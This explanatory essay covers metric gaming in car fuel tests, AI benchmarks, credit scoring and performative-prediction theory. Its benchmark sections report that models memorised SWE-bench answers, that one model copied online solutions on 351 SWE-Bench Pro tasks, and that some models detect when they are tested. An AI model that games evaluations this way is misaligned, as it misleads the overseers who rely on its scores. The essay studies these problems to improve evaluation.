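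They divided the litres bought by the distance driven since the last fill-up, then compared the result with the car's official laboratory rating. A car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres that uses 6 on the road has a gap of 50 per cent. Because carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel burned, the gap in emissions is the same.

Before 2007 the EU had no binding limit on these emissions, although the ratings appeared on labels and in advertisements. The EU announced a limit that year, passed it into law in 2009, began enforcing it in 2012 and applied it in full from 2015. A carmaker that left its fleet unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. France and Spain tied car taxes to the same ratings in 2008, followed by Germany in 2009 and the Netherlands in 2010.

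Official fuel consumption fell from 6.2 litres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014. Consumption on the road followed the official figure until 2008, then fell only from 6.5 litres to 5.9. The gap between the two was about 12 per cent for the oldest cars in the data and almost 55 per cent for those released in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee calculated that about 65 per cent of the measured gain since the policy began was false, so about 35 per cent was real.

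Company-car drivers may use more fuel than other people, but that would explain the growing gap only if their habits had changed. The researchers controlled for the model of car, the month, the type of fuel and the distance each person drove, and the gap still grew by between 34 and 46 percentage points in their five main versions of the analysis. They had no unaffected carmakers for comparison, because the limit was phased in gradually and required similar progress from all of them. They therefore call the evidence suggestive, but they cannot think of a plausible alternative, and the timing strongly supports their explanation.

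The carmakers used simple methods. They paid the laboratories that carried out the tests, and the rules did not expressly forbid them to send in a modified car. According to industry accounts, they taped over the seams, took off side mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflated the tyres. The gap grew at every large brand, and the differences between individual models did not widen. We would expect this from the example of the shared trick, since an engineer who has learned to prepare one car for the test can prepare the others in the same way.

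In *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars*, the European Court of Auditors (2024) found a similar result for the whole EU. Between 2009 and 2019, average emissions from new cars fell by 16 per cent in the laboratory but by less than 7 per cent on the road, so at most about 44 per cent of the percentage reduction measured in the laboratory was real. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the auditors took their road figures from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation whose sources include the same Dutch fuel cards.

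### Why car buyers may have gained

Reynaert and Sallee argue that customers probably benefited overall when carmakers gamed the official fuel test. In their model, some buyers believe a car's fuel rating even when the seller has gamed it.

With no emissions limit, gaming leads those buyers to overestimate what the car will save them. Some buy a car they would not otherwise have chosen, and the seller can charge more because demand has risen. Under a binding limit, buyers still make mistakes, but gaming also lets a company avoid the expense of honest compliance, and the company passes on part of that saving through lower prices.

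Reynaert and Sallee then simulated the European car market, using estimates of what buyers want and what cars cost to make. Across a wide range of assumptions, the benefit from lower prices was about ten times the loss from mistaken choices, so buyers gained even when gaming fooled them completely. The simulations also suggest that the limit roughly tripled what a single carmaker could gain by gaming while its rivals stayed honest.

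These results count only the buyers' private interests. The researchers put the climate damage at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, valuing a ton of carbon at $40. If the limit was set at the right level, gaming made society worse off, but a regulator should not expect customers to complain. Some users of AI models may be in the same position if a developer passes a safety test without making the everyday product slower or more restrictive. A fuel tax avoids the problem because drivers pay it on every litre, so a flattering laboratory result saves nobody money.

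### What the on-board meters show

The ICCT's first study of data from the fuel meters in new EU cars covered about eight million cars registered from 2021 to 2023. The gap between official and real-world fuel use averaged around 20 per cent for cars with combustion engines, New Energy World reported. That is much smaller than the gap under the old test, but it may be growing again. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) found that the gap for petrol and diesel cars narrowed from 2018 to 2022 and has widened since.

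The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and a combustion engine. By the ICCT's figures, it rose from an average of 265 per cent in 2021 to 400 per cent in 2023. The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed the newest data, from monitors in 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024, in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. These cars emitted 145 grams of CO₂ per kilometre on the road against an official 24, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. Petrol and diesel cars averaged 169 grams on the road.

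By a rough calculation, plug-in hybrids' emissions advantage over ordinary cars is about a fifth as large on the road as in the laboratory. If ordinary cars emit 20 per cent more on the road than their official rating, their 169 grams per kilometre on the road corresponds to about 141 in the laboratory. A plug-in hybrid therefore saves about 117 grams per kilometre in the laboratory but only 24 on the road.

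A carmaker can follow every rule and still improve its rating much more than it cuts emissions, by selling plug-in hybrids to meet its target. The official figure for these cars assumes that people will drive mostly on battery power, but the Court of Auditors points out that many drivers of company cars have no financial reason to recharge, because their employer pays for the petrol.

### Studying for the benchmark

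AI developers can raise a benchmark score by training the model on the kind of task the benchmark contains, which is legal and quite respectable. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this "training on the test task" in a 2024 paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from contamination because the model doesn't have to see the actual questions, just as a pupil can work through practice papers without seeing the exam.

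Researchers compared more than fifty language models on two popular benchmarks, the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Models released after November 2023 scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on material relevant to the task, the newer models' advantage disappeared. So at a given amount of compute, almost none of the measured gain reflected a better underlying model. Developers were also using more compute over the same period, and the gains from that remained. Whether training for the task counts as gaming depends on what the benchmark is for. It is a real improvement for someone who wants a model to answer multiple-choice questions, but not for someone using the exam to measure general knowledge.

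### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

Contamination was the main reason the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified lost credibility. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a set of 500 tasks, each based on a real problem in open-source software. The model receives a description of the problem and the unfixed code, and has to write a repair, which hidden tests grade. Developers soon quoted the score at almost every major model release.

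In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

For the first, the company took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent. In one task, the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84 per cent. The best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent.

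To look for contamination, OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from only a task's ID number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a setting from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required this setting, but the task description left it out.

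The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a model that has seen the original repair has an advantage that programming skill can't provide. Faulty tests also lower the score, while memorised answers raise it. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful progress in real software work, but it did not estimate how much of the score came from memorised answers.

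The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, because contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones, which counts somewhat against this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, makes the more practical complaint that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check them.

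### Rewriting the tasks

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the contribution of memory by disguising the tasks. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some passages without changing their behavior. The faults in the software and the standard for a correct repair stayed the same.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Share of the score that survived |
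|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |

The last model was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its result is not directly comparable with the others. New names caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the problem descriptions had almost no effect. The models also needed more steps on the disguised tasks. DeepSeek's took more than twice as many, mostly to navigate the code.

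The disguise may simply have made the tasks harder for every model. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 (17.27 per cent) both with and without the disguise. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a drop of a fifth, roughly what the disguise caused on the old benchmark, would have been only about four tasks, which could easily be chance.

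It is also unclear whether all the lost points were false. A model that knows Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, is more useful to the many programmers who work with it, but that knowledge gives it no advantage on a company's private code. The 75 to 92 per cent of the score that survived is therefore a reasonable estimate of the real share for a buyer whose software is unfamiliar to the model, and probably too low for a buyer who uses the same popular projects as the benchmark. This estimate applies to the whole score. The real share of the latest few points gained could be much smaller, and nobody has measured it.

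Other evidence suggests that the strongest models depend less on memory than the recitations imply. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a different programming benchmark, compared models' successful solutions with the original human code. The average similarity of the added lines was only about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical. This rules out widespread word-for-word copying, though a model could still remember the idea behind a repair and write it differently.

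SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, provides a more direct test. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89.

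During the repairs, Dan and colleagues discovered that one leading model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked its access, it still passed 237 of them, so about two thirds of these successes were within its real ability. With outside access blocked, the best system solved 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks that remained. Some of that reflects clearer instructions, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prevent models from memorising answers during training. Even so, memorisation seems unlikely to account for most of the rise from 23.3 per cent.

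### When rankings survive

An older set of experiments is even more favourable to benchmarks. Throughout the 2010s, researchers compared image-recognition systems using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Thousands of them worked for years to improve their scores on the same test images, which should have been ideal conditions for gaming. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and reported the results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

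Every system did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. But their ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. By that measure, all of the gain was real, even though the scores were too high. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later attributed most of the drop to an unintended bias in how the replicators selected their photographs, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020).

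Moritz Hardt, who helped found the theory of strategic classification, generalizes from results like these in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He argues that models' rankings often carry over to new data, though their absolute scores rarely do. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers benchmarks broken but fixable and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws.

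Hardt's argument is strongest where everyone prepares in the same way. The ImageNet competitors mostly trained on the same photographs, whereas language model developers choose their own data and may prepare for a benchmark a great deal or not at all. These differences in preparation can change how the models rank, so Hardt and his co-authors gave every model the same extra training before comparing them.

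Rankings are also more useful to a customer choosing between two models, who mainly needs to know which is better, than to a regulator with a pass mark, who needs the scores themselves to be accurate. If gaming adds ten points to every developer's score, the ranking doesn't change, but a system that deserves 60 now meets a pass mark of 70.

### Why the share is unknown for safety

A safety regulator could commission fresh tests, as the ImageNet researchers did. If a model's rate of harmful answers falls from 10 to 2 per cent on a public test but from 10 to 6 per cent on newly written questions, half of the measured gain carries over. Fresh tests would also expose a developer that had merely trained its model to refuse the published examples.

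But the new questions are still a test, and the equivalent of petrol bought at the pump would be the harm people suffer once the model is in use. That harm depends on who uses the model, what they attempt and which other safeguards are in place. Many incidents never reach a regulator, and for catastrophic harms there may be no incidents to count. Developers can also choose which results to publish, and some models can detect when they are being tested, so even an honest comparison of two tests may overstate the real share.

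Reynaert and Sallee also had several years of data on cars released before the rating carried any penalty, so they could see how large the gap had been when carmakers had less reason to widen it. AI companies have published safety results only under commercial and political pressure, and they change their products and tests so often that a comparable early baseline is hard to find.

For some safety metrics, it is unclear which direction of error to worry about. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that OpenAI wanted the benchmark partly to judge how well its models could act on their own, which counted towards a risk level in the company's safety framework, so a high score was a warning. Memorised answers would make a model look more dangerous than it was and trigger precautions too early. Faulty tests that reject correct work would make it look safer than it was, and a company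 that wanted to avoid the precautions would have little reason to fix the tests.

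## What happens when the regulator keeps revising the metric

A regulator that sees firms gaming its metric will usually revise the rule to fit the latest results. Firms then respond to the revised rule, which changes the results again. Performative prediction is the study of whether this process stabilizes and, if it does, how good the resulting rule is. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the theory in *Performative Prediction*, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed the field.

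### Stable rules and optimal rules

The theory describes a rule by its parameters, θ, which may be a single pass mark or the weights in a long formula. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that people or firms produce once rule θ is in force. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the rule does on one case z, such as a borrower or an AI model. The performative risk of a rule is its average loss on the data it brings about:

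PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

A change in θ affects this average twice, because it changes both the verdicts and the cases.

In a hypothetical example, a bank has two equally large groups of very risky borrowers. If its forecasts had no effect, 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second would default. But the bank charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default, and less to the others. The actual default rate rises by a fifth of a percentage point for each point the forecast is above 50 per cent, and falls by the same amount for each point below.

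If the bank forecasts 70 per cent for the first group, 74 per cent default. It refits its forecast to 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent default. This is retraining, whose formal name is repeated risk minimization. In each round the bank chooses the rule that would have done best on the data the last rule produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ)

The forecasts approach 75 per cent for the first group and 25 per cent for the second. At those values, the forecasts match the outcomes, so refitting changes nothing. The bank has reached a stable rule, called a performatively stable point.

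It could do slightly better by exaggerating. If it forecast 83.3 and 16.7 per cent, then 76.7 per cent of the first group and 23.3 per cent of the second would default. Each forecast would be wrong by 6.7 points. But if we count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because both groups would have become more predictable. No other forecasts of this form have a lower error, so this is the optimal rule, or performative optimum. It is optimal only by the bank's measure, since the higher interest pushes more of the first group into default. (Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to make the same distinction, with the same algebra.)

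In Hardt and colleagues' game, the optimal rule is the one Jury would choose, because Jury, as the leader, takes the response into account before committing to a rule. A regulator that only retrains never does this, and it would also find an optimal rule hard to recognise. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a regulator can check whether a rule is stable using data from that rule alone, but to check whether it is optimal, the regulator must know what would happen under every other rule.

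### When retraining converges

Suppose a regulator publishes the score it expects from a typical AI model and revises the figure each round to match the scores developers achieve. Developers treat the figure partly as a target, so each point the regulator adds to it raises their scores by half a point. Suppose also that publishing 60 would produce scores of exactly 60, which makes 60 the stable figure. If the regulator starts at 68, it then moves to 64, 62 and 61, halving its distance from 60 each round.

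If developers compete to beat the published figure, each point added to it might raise their scores by 1.2 points. The same regulator would then move its figure from 68 to 69.6 and then 71.5, and its error would grow from 8 to 9.6 and then 11.5. A figure of 60 would still be stable, but retraining would move the regulator's figure further from it.

The general theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on the sensitivity, ε, which limits how far the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the cases in one population would have to move to turn it into the other. The theorem also depends on two properties of the loss function. Its smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the data change by one unit. Its strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the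 loss curves upwards, so a high γ means that the loss rises quickly as the rule moves away from the best one.

If the current rule is a distance *d* from the stable one, its data differ from the stable rule's data by at most ε*d*. A shift of that size moves the best-fitting rule by at most β/γ times as much. After one round of retraining, the distance is therefore at most *d* × εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable rule from any starting point. With squared error, β equals γ, so the factors of 0.5 and 1.2 in the example are values of ε.

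When εβ/γ is 1 or more, retraining can fail. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the conditions on the loss are necessary for the guarantee. For example, if the loss is a straight line, with no curvature, retraining can jump between 1 and −1 for ever, however weakly people respond, because nothing penalises the regulator for going to an extreme.

Convergence can also be slow. Reducing an error of 8 to below 1 takes about three rounds at a factor of 0.5 but twenty at 0.9, which is forty years if the regulator revises its rule every two years. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no better general guarantee is possible for retraining that uses only the latest data. It also shows that fitting each rule to the average of the last two rounds raises the limit for convergence from 1 to about 1.15, in a related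 version of the theory that measures sensitivity differently.

Averaging can help more when the regulator keeps overshooting. Suppose that developers' scores fall by 1.2 points for each point the regulator adds, perhaps because some developers give up. Ordinary retraining then produces errors of 8, −9.6 and 11.5, which keep growing. Retraining on the average of the last two rounds produces errors of 8, −9.6, 1.0, 5.2, −3.7 and −0.9, which shrink overall and continue to do so. If the errors are growing in one direction, as in the earlier example, averaging only slows their growth.

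The theorem also assumes that the distribution map never changes, so a rule would produce the same data no matter when the regulator introduced it. This is a poor assumption for AI, where models improve quickly for reasons unrelated to regulation. If the stable figure in the first example rose by 5 points every round, retraining would end up 10 points behind it and stay there.

### Why pass marks can prevent a settlement

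Thresholds are dangerous because a small change in a rule can cause a large change in behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example that we can adapt to AI. Each year a regulator publishes a forecast, between 0 and 1, of the share of AI models that will have a certain fault. A forecast of 0.5 or higher alarms every developer into fixing the fault, so the true share is 0. If the forecast is lower, no developer fixes it, and the true share is 1.

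A forecast of 0 leads to a fault in every model, so the regulator revises the forecast to 1. Developers then fix the fault, and the regulator changes the forecast back to 0. The forecasts keep alternating, and each has a squared error of 1, the maximum. No rule is stable, because no forecast matches the outcome it produces. The optimal forecast is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25.

No finite ε can describe this response, because even the smallest step across 0.5 reverses the outcome. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common wherever decision-makers act on a cut-off. For example, some schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level.

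A pass mark has a less drastic effect in an industry with thousands of companies, where raising it by one point would make a few of them give up and the data would change gradually. If there are only five developers, one company giving up changes a fifth of the data. The regulator's loss function can also cause problems if it simply counts wrong verdicts, because it then jumps from 0 to 1 at the pass mark and is neither smooth nor convex. The theorem doesn't apply to such a loss, even if developers hardly respond.

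### Choosing among rules at random

Anagnostides and colleagues showed that when feedback is strong, finding a stable rule is hard in general, whether by retraining or by any other method. Finding even an approximately stable rule is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is above 1, and if the regulator wants high precision, it need only be slightly above 1. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would want to depart from alone) in a general game, for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient method. The result holds even for squared error and a straight-line response.

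They also proved that any method that repeatedly tries a rule and refits it may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A regulator with a single number to set can avoid this problem if the response is continuous. In the runaway example, scores would be above any published figure over 60 and below any figure under 60, so the regulator could close in on 60 by repeatedly halving the range. Halving doesn't work for a formula that weighs twenty test results. The problem remains hard if the regulator can also set the cost of gaming, for example through penalties. Whether the problem is hard in the original game of strategic classification is still an open question, but Anagnostides and colleagues suspect it may be easier.

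Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the rule-maker choose at random among several rules. A mixture of rules is stable if no single rule would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. Suppose the regulator in the fault-forecast example publishes 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. Every model has the fault in the first case and none does in the second, so the average squared error is 0.2601. The best single forecast for the same outcomes is 0.5, with an error of 0.25. The mixture is therefore within about 0.01 of being stable.

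An even mix of 0 and 1 produces the same outcomes, but its error is 1, 0.75 higher than that of the best single forecast. So retraining in this example alternates between two rules that are far from stable even when mixed.

The regulator can find a good mixture with a no-regret algorithm, which revises a rule so that its average loss over many rounds comes to be no worse than that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, whatever data arrive. When the loss is strongly convex, the regulator can do this by refitting the rule to all past rounds instead of just the last one. Starting from a forecast of 1, it would publish 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, approaching 0.5.

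Farina and Perdomo proved that an even mixture of all the rules a no-regret algorithm has used is approximately stable, without assuming anything about how people respond. The proof works because the no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who, like a developer, sees each rule before choosing the data. They also extended the result to populations that react to the whole history of rules, a case the basic theory leaves out.

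For squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, their result bounds the remaining gap after *T* rounds by (ln *T* + 1)/*T*. The bound is 0.33 after ten rounds and 0.056 after a hundred, which is too loose to help a regulator much if it revises its rules only every year or two. It would also be hard to persuade companies that plan years ahead to accept a legal threshold chosen at random. The mixture doesn't leave developers uncertain the way a random audit would, because the theory assumes they can respond to whichever rule the regulator has drawn.

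### A stable rule can pass unsafe models

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that developers will raise their test scores by up to five points to reach a pass mark. There is one developer at each whole-number true score, those at 70 or above are safe, and the regulator learns after each round which developers were safe. It starts with a pass mark of 70 and refits it to each round's results, keeping the current mark if no other would have done better.

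| Pass mark | True scores of developers who score exactly the mark | Unsafe | Safe | Next mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65 to 70 | 5 | 1 | 71 |
| 71 | 66 to 71 | 4 | 2 | 72 |
| 72 | 67 to 72 | 3 | 3 | 72 |

When the pass mark is 72, three unsafe developers and three safe ones get the same score. On these data, a mark of 73 would have failed all six, replacing three wrong passes with three wrong failures, so the regulator stays at 72 and passes three unsafe developers in every round. A mark of 75 would produce no mistakes, but the regulator can't discover this by refitting, because its data only show how developers behave when the mark is 72.

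Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable rule is close to an optimal one if people respond weakly and the loss is strongly convex. The distance between the two rules is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. The bound doesn't cover the pass mark in the table, because counting mistakes is not a strongly convex loss. It also becomes too loose to be useful as ε grows. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable rule has the highest performative risk of any rule.

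Even an optimal rule can be a poor one if the loss function is poorly chosen. In the earlier example, the published figure of 60 is stable and optimal because it predicts developers' scores without error. It would still be both if half of every score came from gaming.

### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They took 18,357 real credit records, about 45 per cent of them from people who had defaulted, and assumed that borrowers could manipulate three of the ten features in each record: the share of their available credit they were using, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. In each round the lender refitted a standard statistical model of default. Every borrower then lowered their predicted risk by shifting each of the three features by ε times its weight in the model. This gaming did not change anyone's actual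 chance of default.

Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, the rule swung back and forth when ε was large. The researchers' figures imply that the theorem guarantees convergence only if ε is below about 0.027, and of the values they tried, only 0.01 was that low. Retraining also converged at other small values, so a regulator's rule can be stable even if the industry fails the theorem's condition.

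Borrowers were still altering their features when the lender reached a stable rule, and its model had adjusted to this. The credit records were real, but the researchers invented the borrowers' response. The simulation therefore illustrates the theorem but cannot be used to estimate ε for real borrowers, let alone for AI developers.

### Default models in the mortgage boom

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied how real forecasts fared when lenders' incentives changed. Between 1997 and 2006, the share of new American subprime mortgages that lenders securitized rose from about 30 per cent to almost 85 per cent. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value, but not what a loan officer had learned from an interview, such as whether the borrower was likely to lose their job. Like Keys and colleagues,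 Rajan and colleagues argue that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan, so the borrowers they accepted at any given score became riskier.

Lenders came to rely much more on the figures investors could see. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model of default to loans made from 1997 to 2000. It predicted too few defaults among later loans, and the shortfall grew as lenders sold more of their loans. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small deposits or little proof of income, for whom a loan officer's judgement would have been most valuable. The researchers also fitted a model to loans from only the first part of the early period and used it to predict defaults on poorly documented loans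 from 1999 and 2000. Its average error was about zero, so the first model did not fail merely because the later loans were newer.

Falling house prices explain some of the later defaults, but the model also predicted too few defaults for loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were still rising. In a stricter test, Rajan and colleagues repeatedly refitted the model to more recent loans and allowed for the change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan. This is close to retraining, but about half of the error remained, presumably because lenders' behaviour was still changing.

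The rating agencies' own revisions came late. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60 per cent in November 2007, when the value of securities backed by subprime loans was already falling.

It is clearer that these models failed than why they did. Rajan and colleagues did not know how much each lender securitized, so they had to compare years in which much else was changing. Bubb and Kaufman's argument about the 620 threshold also applies here, since lenders might have relied on credit scores because official guidelines encouraged it. In the published version, Rajan and colleagues (2015) describe behaviour closer to gaming, in which lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported figures even when unreported information pointed to a worse borrower. This episode is still an imperfect test of performative prediction,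 because investors' demand for securities also drove the growth in loan sales, regardless of what the default models predicted.

### The trade in authorised-user accounts

The makers of the FICO score competed more directly with people trying to beat their formula. The contest concerned authorised users, who can spend on someone else's credit card without being liable for the debt.

*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) traces the problem to an American regulation of 1975. Married women had complained that they could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts in their husbands' names alone. The regulation required lenders to report accounts on which a spouse was an authorised user, and to consider them when that spouse applied for credit. Lenders generally reported all authorised users without marking which ones were spouses, so FICO gave authorised-user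 accounts the same weight as a person's own. A new authorised user's credit record immediately showed the account's whole history, including the years before they were added.

Companies began selling authorized-user status to strangers in about 2007. The buyer paid a fee, part of which went to the cardholder, and got a better credit record but no card. Under older versions of FICO, joining an account with a better history could raise a score by as much as 400 points, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*.

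American Banker's *Crackdown on Piggybacking Creates Unintentional Woes* reported that major lenders complained. In June 2007 Fair Isaac, the company behind the score, announced that the next version, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. It reversed that decision in July 2008, saying it had found a way to restore the accounts while greatly reducing the effect of tampering (Fair Isaac, 2008). It estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users, and said the change would help lenders meet their legal duties. American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08* reported that the reversal delayed the new score by at least a few months. The score came out in early 2009, as FICO (2009) noted when it released versions for car loans and bank cards.

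The weight on these accounts went from full, to none in the announced plan, to partial. This looks a little like the forecasts of 1, 0 and 0.5 in the earlier example, but the law and lenders' complaints caused the changes, and the company never released the version with no weight.

Avery and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, used their own scoring model and 232,467 credit records to estimate how much buyers could have gained. They simulated adding one excellent account, opened in 1987, with a $15,000 limit and no missed payments. In the simulation, the average score rose by 6.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The average for people with no more than two accounts of their own rose from 44.6 to 64.0, and more than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up into the next category.

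They also rebuilt their model without any authorised-user accounts, and it predicted new defaults almost as well. A standard measure of its ability to separate good borrowers from bad fell only from 57.1 to 57.0, although it generally fell more for people with short credit records. This suggests that Fair Isaac could have dropped the accounts with little loss of accuracy. However, the data dated from 2003 and 2004, before the companies appeared, so they can't show how much the trade damaged the score.

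People continued to buy authorised-user status after FICO 08. Lenders decide for themselves when to adopt a new version, which can take years, and until they do, an account that no longer does much for the new score can still raise the old one. ProSight, a financial industry association, says the buying still happens openly and calls it a significant challenge for lenders.

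## Whether the regulator or the developer adapts faster

The theory of retraining assumes that developers finish responding to one rule before the regulator writes the next. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) and let both sides learn at their own pace. They showed that the slower side in effect becomes the leader, because the faster side has time to settle on a best response between the slower side's moves.

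Their running example is a spam filter. If an email company keeps the same filter for months, spammers learn to beat it, so the company has to choose a filter that will still work after they have learned. If the company instead retrains its filter every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the filter the spammers studied will have been replaced before most of their emails arrive. The spammers then do best to write emails that will still get through after the company has reacted.

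### Two equilibria

Let θ be the regulator's rule and μ the developers' combined behaviour, such as how far they push up their results. The regulator's loss is L(μ, θ) and the developers' loss is R(μ, θ). A slow regulator does best at the first of these equilibria, and slow developers do best at the second:

Regulator leads: the θ with the lowest L(μ\*(θ), θ), where μ\*(θ) is the developers' best response to θ

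Developers lead: the μ with the lowest R(μ, θ\*(μ)), where θ\*(μ) is the rule that best fits the data from μ

Zrnic and colleagues proved that when the regulator adapts more slowly than developers, repeated play approaches the equilibrium in which the regulator moves first and developers respond. The regulator's rule in that equilibrium is the optimal rule of performative prediction. When the regulator adapts faster, play approaches the equilibrium in which developers move first. They assume that developers learn from experience, so that over time their average result is as good as if they had picked the best single course of action from the start. The faster side must also have time to finish adapting, or nearly finish, before the slower one moves again, and developers must keep to a fixed pace that the regulator knows.

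A slow regulator can approach the optimal rule without knowing in advance how developers will respond. It changes its rule slightly in a random direction, waits for developers to adjust, measures its loss and uses the result to decide where to move next. This takes many rounds, because the upper bound on its average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many. A regulator that revises its rules every two years will have to predict most of developers' response instead of discovering it by trial and error.

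### When both sides prefer the developers to lead

In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a regulator predicts quality by multiplying a measured feature by a weight. Without gaming, the best weight is 1. Developers can freely raise the feature by up to 2 units, and if they all raise it by *m*, the best weight falls to 1/(1 + *m*²).

If the regulator leads, developers take its rule as given and raise the feature by the full 2 units. The regulator expects this and sets a weight of 0.2, so gaming adds 0.4 to each prediction. If the developers lead, they know that more gaming will make the regulator trust the feature less, so they stop at 1 unit. The regulator then sets a weight of 0.5, and gaming adds 0.5. The regulator's avoidable loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25 because the feature is less distorted.

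This example depends on every developer shifting by the same amount. A regulator that could subtract a constant from all its predictions would undo the gaming completely. The second example uses logistic regression, a standard method of estimating the probability that a case belongs to one of two classes, such as safe and unsafe. Only the unsafe developers game the measurement, so no uniform correction would undo it. Zrnic and colleagues proved that neither side does worse when the developers lead, whatever the original data look like.

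In their simulations, when 10 or 50 per cent of cases were good and the limit on gaming was 2 units, both sides did clearly better with the developers leading. The advantage disappeared in the long run when 90 per cent were good or the limit was 1 unit. The advantage again comes from unsafe developers holding back, because if they game the measurement too much, it becomes useless and the regulator stops relying on it.

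There is reason to doubt that AI companies would behave this way. The logistic model measures developers only by how much gaming adds to their scores, but a heavier weight on the measurement also lowers an unsafe developer's starting score. Counting that effect could reverse the developers' preference.

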